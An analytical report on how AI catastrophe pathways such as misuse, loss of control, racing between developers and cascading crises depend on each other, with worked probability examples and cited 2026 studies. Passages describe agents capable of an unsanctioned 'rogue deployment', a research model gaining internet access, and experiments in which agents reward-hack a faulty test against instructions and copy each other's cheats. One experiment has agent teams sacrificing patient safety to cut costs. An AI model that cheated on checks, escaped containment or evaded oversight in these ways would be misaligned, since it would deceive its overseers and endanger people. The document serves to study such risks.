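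Most benchmarks test useful work, so claims about dangerous abilities need separate evidence. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that better prediction of text has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. For loss of control, the best evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without human knowledge. The skills they would need, such as programming and working for long stretches, are largely the same ones that make a model valuable to its developer and to a criminal.

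The link to biological weapons is probably weaker. A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but someone still has to carry it out, and no general index measures how much the explanation helps. An analyst might therefore assume a strong correlation between hacking and loss of control, and weaker correlations between each of those and biological weapons.

### Does progress jump?

A driver makes pathways dependent only if its state is uncertain. At the imaginary developer from the first section, the model had a 20% chance of reaching a critical level of hacking skill, and misuse and escape coincided in 2.8% of years instead of the 1.6% expected under independence. If the model were certain to reach that level, misuse would have a probability of 40%, escape 30%, and both 12%, which is the product of the two. Both risks would be much higher, but learning that one had happened would no longer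 be evidence about the other. In this example, the excess overlap is greatest when the chance of reaching the critical level is 50%. Whether progress is steady enough to forecast therefore makes a large difference to how dependent the pathways are.

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that look like a jump. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's base models predict unseen text. (A base model is one that has finished pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet had further training.) The measure is log-perplexity, or loss:

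log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to what came next)

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity, for which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct continuation was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

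The size of the change depends on how the line is drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Thirteen models is a small sample, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz doubts Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but concedes it is possible.

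Even if the break is real, it may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, its models benefited from two years of research at once. On this account, the curve is steep because delayed progress arrived all together, and the earlier slope was unusually flat. A risk model would still count this as a jump, since safeguards would have to cope with two years of progress in a few months, but the steep slope would be a poor basis for forecasting progress in 2027.

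Loss also does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss curve shows a break in early 2026, but ECI and METR's own index do not. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer output, which would let benchmark scores and loss change independently.

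Progress on ECI did accelerate earlier. Epoch AI found that several measures rose faster in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of the four measures it tested, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Some abilities can therefore stay on their old trend when the general index jumps, so an analyst shouldn't adjust every pathway by the same amount.

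Anthropic may also have had a capability jump. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at the company advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the continuing speed-up, because it now does much of the research. But most of the evidence the investigators found most informative is redacted.

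In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, but the rate for the frontier as a whole did not double twice. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. If Anthropic was catching up with a known technique, its speed-up should level off. If AI is instead speeding up the research that produces better AI, the speed-up could keep growing.

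The sharpest contrast between one generation of models and the next came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For a test called Zero Energy, it built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months on the network and that AISI expected it to hold for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do.

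Success at a task can go from rare to common without an equally abrupt change in skill. Suppose an intrusion takes 40 steps and a mistake in any of them ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 1.5% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 67%. Real attackers can often retry, which changes the numbers, but success still rises steeply over some range of per-step accuracy. The same is true of catastrophes that need a long chain of successful actions, so smooth progress can produce a sudden rise in risk.

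This helps reconcile AISI's result with what Google DeepMind reported in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. The company's position has since become less clear. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published at the end of November and reported by The News International.

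Overall, there is good evidence for at least one capability jump since 2024, and suggestive evidence that jumps are getting larger. For a joint model, the gap between what AI systems can do and what safeguards were built to stop matters more than the shape of any one company's capability curve. Even if capabilities improve steadily, that gap can open quickly if a pathway has a capability threshold and nobody knows exactly where it is.

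### When better models help the defenders

A model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find weaknesses before an attacker does. Thesis9 reports that the quickest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A company could afford to run such an attack on itself every week. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organizations to reassess their resilience now. Whether they do so largely determines whether a capability jump raises or lowers risk.

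Suppose that criminals make 100 serious attempts a year and 10 succeed. After a capability jump, they make 200. Some targets respond by using the new models to find and fix their own flaws. The success rate falls from 10% to 2% against those targets and rises to 20% against the rest. About 15 attacks succeed if 70% of targets have responded, and fewer than 8 if 90% have. The jump makes this pathway less likely only if more than about 83% of targets have responded.

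Defenders have less time in biology than in software. Software companies can ship a fix within days, but vaccines take much longer to develop, test and distribute, and early detection does not undo an outbreak. A single jump could therefore leave the world somewhat safer from hacking after a year or two but more exposed to engineered pathogens. An analyst who gave both pathways a positive link to capability would have the wrong sign for hacking. Timing also matters, because attackers may be able to use a new model on the day they get it, while a hospital can take months to replace its software.

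Better models might also be better at monitoring other models. It is unclear how much this would reduce the risk of losing control, because more accurate models tend to make more of the same mistakes.

### A model of the race

The standard account of how competition erodes safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and the winner's AI either works as intended or causes a disaster for everyone.

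Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A larger μ makes capability matter more, relative to neglecting safety, in deciding the winner. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and with *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

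What the teams choose depends on what they know. First take *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and that all choose the same safety level. If one team adds a small amount of safety, *x*, its gain is *x* in the one case in *n* where it wins. Its chance of winning falls by *x*/μ, and each lost victory costs it *e* × *s*. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (n × e)

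or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Now let everyone know everyone's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. This is worthwhile if the safety it would have left, *s* − Δ, is greater than the value of letting the leader win, (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can deter it by choosing

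s = Δ / e

again with a maximum of 1. A leader with a comfortable advantage can afford to be careful, and one with a rival just behind cannot.

In the intermediate case each team knows only its own capability, and chooses *s* = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), up to 1. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Own capability only | Full information |
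|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Nobody knows the real values of *e* and μ, so these percentages are not forecasts, and the comparisons between rows are more useful. Disaster is more likely with more enmity and, in these examples, with more teams. It is much less likely when skill matters more than risk-taking.

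Surprisingly, teams that know nothing are the safest in every row. Moving from private to full information can raise or lower the risk, and it lowers the risk in two rows. This bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its loss data. Pachocki acknowledged that the data give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in the model that kind of knowledge can make teams less careful. But developers can't agree on limits without some shared measure of progress, and the model doesn't include agreements.

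The model has only one kind of disaster, but it is easy to extend to two. Suppose the same safety level, *s*, protects against two pathways, each with a probability of 0.2 × (1 − *s*), and enmity between two teams with no information is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The safety level is then 1 or 0.5, so each pathway has a probability of 0 or 10%, averaging 5%. The probability that both occur is 0.5%, twice what it would be if the pathways were independent, because enmity affects both.

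*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, presents a later model in which developers compete over many rounds. The results depend heavily on how soon someone can reach supremacy. If it can happen soon, developers who ignore safety win at society's expense, and regulation helps. If supremacy is far off, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, and a rule that made everyone cautious would then do harm.

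*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, when developers are similar, raising the price of computing power improves safety only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, which fits the earlier result about comfortable leads. But subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes matters worse.

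None of these models has been fitted to data about AI companies. They show that competition can erode safety under plausible assumptions, and which assumptions matter most, but not how much a given increase in competition raises the risk from any pathway.

### What developers have written and done

Some companies' safety rules account for race pressure. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would add little to a danger that someone else had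 already created. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses, since a careful developer that loses its customers to a careless one may protect nobody. But they make the companies' safeguards dependent on each other. Suppose each of two developers independently has a 10% chance of dropping a particular safeguard in a given year for reasons of its own. Both would drop it in 1% of years, and exactly one would in another 18%. If the other developer then follows half the time, the chance that both end the year without the safeguard rises from 1% to 10%. In reactor safety terms, the clause is a coupling factor, and it is unusual in being written down.

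Other evidence from 2026 suggests that race pressure does not always prevent a developer from pausing. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From September 20 to October 1, it also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

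The pauses are evidence that companies in a race will sometimes stop. They are consistent with Armstrong et al.'s model, in which teams nearly always choose some safety because a disaster would hurt them too. But the pauses lasted less than a month in total, and OpenAI still had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for AISI's tests. A company giving up six months, or its lead, would be much stronger evidence.

The second pause also followed a failure of containment, which threatens the developer before anyone else. A company has more reason to pause for that than for a slightly higher chance that a stranger will misuse its model in two years. If so, race pressure should weaken safeguards against misuse more than safeguards against escape, and an analyst should give the two pathways different sensitivities to that pressure.

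The largest developers are now discussing how to slow down together. Pachocki proposed "common limits", defined partly by loss, that no company would pass until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Two of them, as Lorica summarizes, are that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A limit could thus reduce race pressure on one part of development and increase it on another.

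### Risks that a race can lower

A close race makes it harder for any one project to gain lasting control over everyone else, because a lead that rivals can soon close is a weak basis for permanent power. Recent history gives this some support. On nostalgebraist's reading of ECI, OpenAI dominated the frontier for a while after its acceleration in 2024, but Anthropic caught up after its own acceleration a year later.

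The race model can show the trade-off with one added assumption. With two teams, full information and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its advantage, Δ. Suppose that, if there is no disaster, the leader achieves lasting dominance with probability Δ. With a narrow lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 80% and that of dominance is 4%. With a wide lead of 0.8, the probabilities are 20% and 64%. The chance of either bad outcome is 84% in both cases. A moderate lead of 0.5 lowers it to 75%.

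The assumption and the numbers are invented, but the conflict is real. The large subsidy to one developer that Jensen and colleagues discuss, a merger of rival projects, or a government decision to back a national champion would each move the world toward the wide lead. Someone who assessed only accidents would recommend all three, while someone who assessed only the concentration of power might reject them all.

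Rivalry between AI developers can protect against domination, but this depends on leads staying small. Developers who believe that the winner will take everything may accept military backing or hide their progress, which could help a small group seize power if it gets ahead.

### How the two drivers feed each other

Leads may not stay small if AI speeds up AI research. Cotra estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting for the company's progress to have doubled. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows as before, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour increases, then

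speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because each new idea is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and it inherits METR's unpublished evidence that AI is the main cause.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether the process could sustain itself through a loop in which better AI does more research and more research produces better AI. Davidson takes a doubling of progress without more computing power than usual as a sign that experiments are not yet the bottleneck, though they could become one. He therefore makes only a moderate update toward an intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. Google DeepMind's report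 of steady progress is a reason for caution, since the same loop should operate there.

If the loop is strong, capability growth also changes the race, because a small lead could grow into a large one. That makes losing worse and so raises enmity. The pressure is greatest while the contenders are level. Once one of them pulls ahead, it could take more safety precautions, but the risk of lasting dominance would rise. Competition also speeds up capability growth by attracting money and computing power, and it gives each company a reason to automate its research before it can check the results. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to make the sacrifices safety requires and sudden capability growth as separate ways in which alignment techniques fail together, but a race can cause both.

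If a capability jump makes an intense race more likely, treating the two as independent underestimates how often they coincide. Suppose each has a 20% chance of occurring in some period. If they were independent, they would coincide 4% of the time. But if the chance of an intense race is 50% with a jump and 12.5% without one, they coincide 10% of the time, although the overall chance of a race is still 20%. Most pathways are most dangerous when a jump and an intense race coincide, and a list of drivers that gave only their separate probabilities would not show that this had become two and a half times as likely.

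The pathways share other causes too. Grey and Segerie list unpredictability as an amplifier because safety measures lag when abilities appear sooner than experts expect. Governments that lack technical staff would respond slowly to any of the pathways. Dependence on a few suppliers of chips and computing services exposes many developers to the same faults. Weak security at AI companies may matter most, since one theft can lead to both misuse and loss of control. If the thief is a rival developer, the theft also narrows the leader's advantage, which makes lasting dominance less likely and gives everyone a reason to hurry.

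## How one AI catastrophe pathway can set off another

In a cascade, one failure or catastrophe raises the probability of the next. A common cause works differently. For example, a stolen model can lead to both misuse and loss of control, even if neither makes the other more likely. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) calls cascades "domino effects" and common causes "common stresses", and uses both to explain why crises in several global systems happen at the same time.

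Both patterns make events coincide, so counting coincidences can't tell them apart. At the imaginary developer from the first section, misuse happened in 16% of years, escape in 10% and both in 2.8%, because a shared driver (hacking skill) affected both. A cascade can produce exactly the same figures. Suppose that skill makes no difference, but that a customer's break-in exposes passwords which the model can later use to leave its sandbox. Escape then has a probability of 17.5% after misuse and 8.6% otherwise, which again averages 10%. The two explanations disagree only about what happens when someone intervenes:

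| Measure | P(escape) with a shared driver | P(escape) with a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Change exposed passwords after every break-in | 10% | 8.6% |
| Prevent all misuse | 10% | 8.6% |
| Keep the model below the critical skill level | 5% | 10% |

Changing the passwords cuts the link between the two pathways, which helps only in the cascade. There, it lowers the probability that both events happen from 2.8% to 1.4%. The probability of at least one event stays at 23.2%, because the change prevents an escape only when a misuse has already happened. Cutting links is therefore most valuable when the later event is much worse than the earlier one.

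In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw the same distinction for infrastructure and warn that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. The order of events provides some evidence, but a shared driver may affect one pathway sooner than another. A known mechanism is better evidence, and an experiment that directly changes only one event is better still.

### From a cyberattack to a war

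*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical cascade in 2040. AI runs much of daily life, disinformation has eroded public trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The sequence starts with one familiar pathway, misuse for hacking, and ends with another, war between states. The steps are Kasirzadeh's, and the last column adds places where the sequence could stop.

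| Step | Why it leads to the next | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power grids | The attack disables many grids at once | Different software on different grids, manual operation |
| Blackouts across continents | Essential services and markets need electricity | Backup power, restarting the grid in separate sections |
| Economic crash | Markets were already unstable, and people lose income and supplies | Trading halts, emergency lending, food and cash relief |
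| Riots and unrest | Distrust hampers efforts to restore order | Local officials and broadcasters whom people still believe |
| Governments cannot coordinate | Each is absorbed in its own crisis, and some see an opportunity | Hotlines and agreed procedures that need no public network |
| Regional conflicts grow into wars | | Human control over the use of force, ceasefires |

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that barriers of this kind work only if they remain usable under the conditions that caused the first failure. For example, a hospital's generator will run out of fuel in a long power cut if the depot that supplies it needs mains electricity to run its pumps.

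The sequence has five links. If each has a 30% chance of leading to the next step, an attack ends in war 0.24% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the figure is 7.8%, or 32 times as high. Blocking any one link stops this sequence, but a crisis can skip steps. A government that blamed a rival state for the cyberattack might retaliate within hours, before any market had crashed.

### Harms that build up

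Kasirzadeh uses the scenario to illustrate an "accumulative" hypothesis about existential risk from AI, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The usual "decisive" hypothesis instead involves one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the probability that a given shock leads to catastrophe depends on the disruptions before it. An assessor who judges each disruption alone would correctly find that none is an existential threat, but would miss their combined threat.

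In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales develops a similar idea with more attention to mechanisms. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and do more damage together than they would separately. The argument has three parts: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their interaction will make matters much worse, and the result will be a catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the outset, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has insatiable goals.

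One pathway can set off another mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and leave governments less effective. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can shield themselves from much of the harm and so have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

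These effects also connect everyday harms to the loss-of-control pathway. If a society has already handed many decisions to AI and struggles to recognize a danger or agree on a response, a takeover would require a less capable AI than it would today. It would also require an AI with a weaker tendency to seek power, because the attempt would be less risky. Someone who estimates the probability of a takeover while picturing today's institutions is therefore estimating a probability conditional on those institutions staying as they are, like the expert who pictured a calm year.

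Bales acknowledges that some interactions reduce harm. For example, dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Bales sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for a threat model, but a probability model has to include them.

Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious than either. They accept that society may be overwhelmed by a combination of disturbances it could manage one at a time, but they do not claim that this "compound failure" is more likely than a single direct catastrophe. They point out that a cascade may change the losses themselves, so an analyst can't simply add up the expected losses estimated for each pathway in isolation.

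They also separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it becomes permanent:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

The last term covers a gradual loss of human control with no disaster along the way. The middle term, the share of catastrophes that are permanent, can be misleading because it can rise even when the world becomes safer. Suppose catastrophes have a probability of 10%, and a fifth of them are permanent. A new safeguard prevents most of the recoverable ones and a few of the permanent ones, so the probability of any catastrophe falls to 4.5% and that of a permanent one falls from 2% to 1.5%. The share of catastrophes that are permanent then rises from 20% to 33%.

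### How strong are the links?

None of these accounts quantifies the links between pathways. Sienicki and Sienicki combine their pathways with a function, Φ, that they call a placeholder. Research on polycrises more broadly has the same gap. *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis* (Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 publications and found that most described the interactions between crises in narrative form. A few mapped them in diagrams, and only one used a system dynamics model.

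The omission matters because the size of a cascade can depend very sharply on the strength of its links. If each disruption causes *g* further disruptions on average, then one initial disruption leads to a total of

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

for *g* below 1. That is 2 disruptions if *g* is 0.5, 5 if it is 0.8 and 10 if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the expected total grows without limit until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of things left to disrupt, ends it. A writer who says only that the links are "strong" has not distinguished a bad week from a collapse.

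Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to track, and replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with early-warning signs and simulations. Bales replies more modestly that the aim is to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to explore, as NASA explores ways a mission might fail without proving that it will. Plausibility justifies research, but it doesn't help someone decide how much to spend on cutting a particular link. Monitoring also can't give much warning of a threshold until researchers have some idea where it lies.

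### A cheat that spreads between AI agents

Researchers can measure a link directly in groups of AI agents by running the same model with and without exposure to another agent's misbehavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments of this kind with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

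When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent had seen another's work. Vaid traced this cheating to a common cause, a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had neither that sentence nor earlier work to look at.

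Cheating also spread between agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even at the lone agents' rate of 7%, a team of 16 independent agents would have a 69% chance of producing at least one cheat. A low individual rate therefore offers a team little protection if the system accepts that cheat and the whole team can see it.

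Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings worked better before a cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the earlier cheat, and 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted.

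Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Shared conditions could explain part of that difference, but the experiments that changed only the record's contents leave little doubt that seeing others cheat causes agents to cheat.

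The strength of the link varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new task in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

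None of this is a catastrophe, and copying a few lines of code is much easier than copying an attack on a power grid. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. But they show that a lone agent's failure rate can be the wrong number to use in a model of many agents working together.

### Problems that nobody owns

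A cascade also requires barriers to fail, and a team of AI agents can fail to stop a problem that a single agent would have fixed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

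Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's behavior on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

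Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers kept to their own parts, so teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice the missed cases or try to fix them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors. An AI model identified the behaviors from transcripts. It had to support every finding with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its judgement. The same behaviors explained the gap less well on the news task.

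Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Although the experiments used only Anthropic's models and simulated patients, they give reason to doubt that adding agents to a process adds barriers. In the blackout sequence, the equivalent would be several grid operators who all notice an anomaly and assume that someone else is handling it.

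### Why feedback defeats a fault tree

The cascades described so far run in one direction, but in a feedback loop an effect influences its own cause. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency coordination, which delays repairs and so prolongs the communications failure. A fault tree can't represent this loop because it traces each event to causes lower in the tree. "Communications fail" would need "repairs fail" beneath it, which would need "communications fail" beneath it, without end. Static Bayesian networks don't allow loops either. Standard fault trees also don't represent how long a failure lasts, which is what this loop changes.

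*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that feedback can dampen or amplify a disturbance. It cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms fell into an unexpected loop, as an example of destructive feedback. A slower loop may already exist inside AI companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a company's code, adds to it, and later reads its own additions as a guide to what is normal. Over months, any bias in the agent's work could spread into the tests meant to detect it. Racing between developers is another loop, because when one developer hurries, the others have more reason to hurry too.

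### Models that include time

A time-sliced network, or dynamic Bayesian network, avoids the problem by copying each variable for every day or hour. Communications on Monday affect repairs on Tuesday, which affect communications on Wednesday, and no arrow points backwards in time.

Suppose an attack cuts communications. Emergency coordination works on the first day, but on each later day that communications are still out, it fails 80% of the time. Repairs succeed on half of the days when coordination works and on a tenth of the days when it doesn't. The chance that communications are still out after seven days is

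0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9)⁶ = 0.15

If the outage did not harm coordination, so that coordination failed only 10% of the time, the figure would be about 1%. A time-sliced network gives probabilities directly, but it also needs many probabilities as inputs. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible states each day and more than a million possible transitions from one day's state to the next. Analysts keep this manageable by letting each variable depend on only a few others.

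System dynamics, the method that Kasirzadeh recommends, tracks quantities that build up and drain away. Imagine a company that learns of 100 new security flaws a week. Its staff could fix 120, but a larger backlog brings more attacks, and dealing with those takes time away from repairs:

flaws fixed per week = 120 − 0.1 × backlog

At a backlog of 190 the staff slowly catch up, but at 210 they keep falling further behind. The tipping point is 200, and although nothing dramatic happens there, a small attack that pushed the company past it could do lasting damage. This example illustrates the accumulative hypothesis on a small scale. The method is good at representing delays and thresholds, but someone has to justify every equation, and a basic model produces a single future. To get probabilities, the analyst has to run it many times with different inputs.

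Agent-based simulation gives each person, company or AI its own rules and contacts, so it can show how the pattern of connections affects the outcome. Vaid's networks used real AI models in place of invented rules. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another, though the experiment was too small to be sure of the difference. Agent-based simulation has two drawbacks. Many sets of rules can produce the same result, and rare outcomes take many runs to observe. An analyst would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 catastrophe at least once.

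### Looking for unsafe control

All of these models require the analyst to know which links exist. One way to find them is STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is based on an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe, for example if it is missing, wrong or late, and what could cause this.

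Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI developer based on public documents. They rejected fault trees because those are used to find broken parts and a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control might have neither. One unsafe action they identified is an order to shut down an AI agent that arrives after the agent has already done harm. This can happen even when everyone and everything works as designed, if an alert sits in a queue or approval takes too long. OpenAI's ability to stop a job within 35 seconds of an order would help little if the alert that prompted the order took half an hour.

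Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a complement to existing practices such as model evaluations. But Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also decline to rank their hazards because there is too little public data to estimate their likelihood or severity. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that as such an analysis becomes more detailed, people may more easily mistake passing it for being safe.

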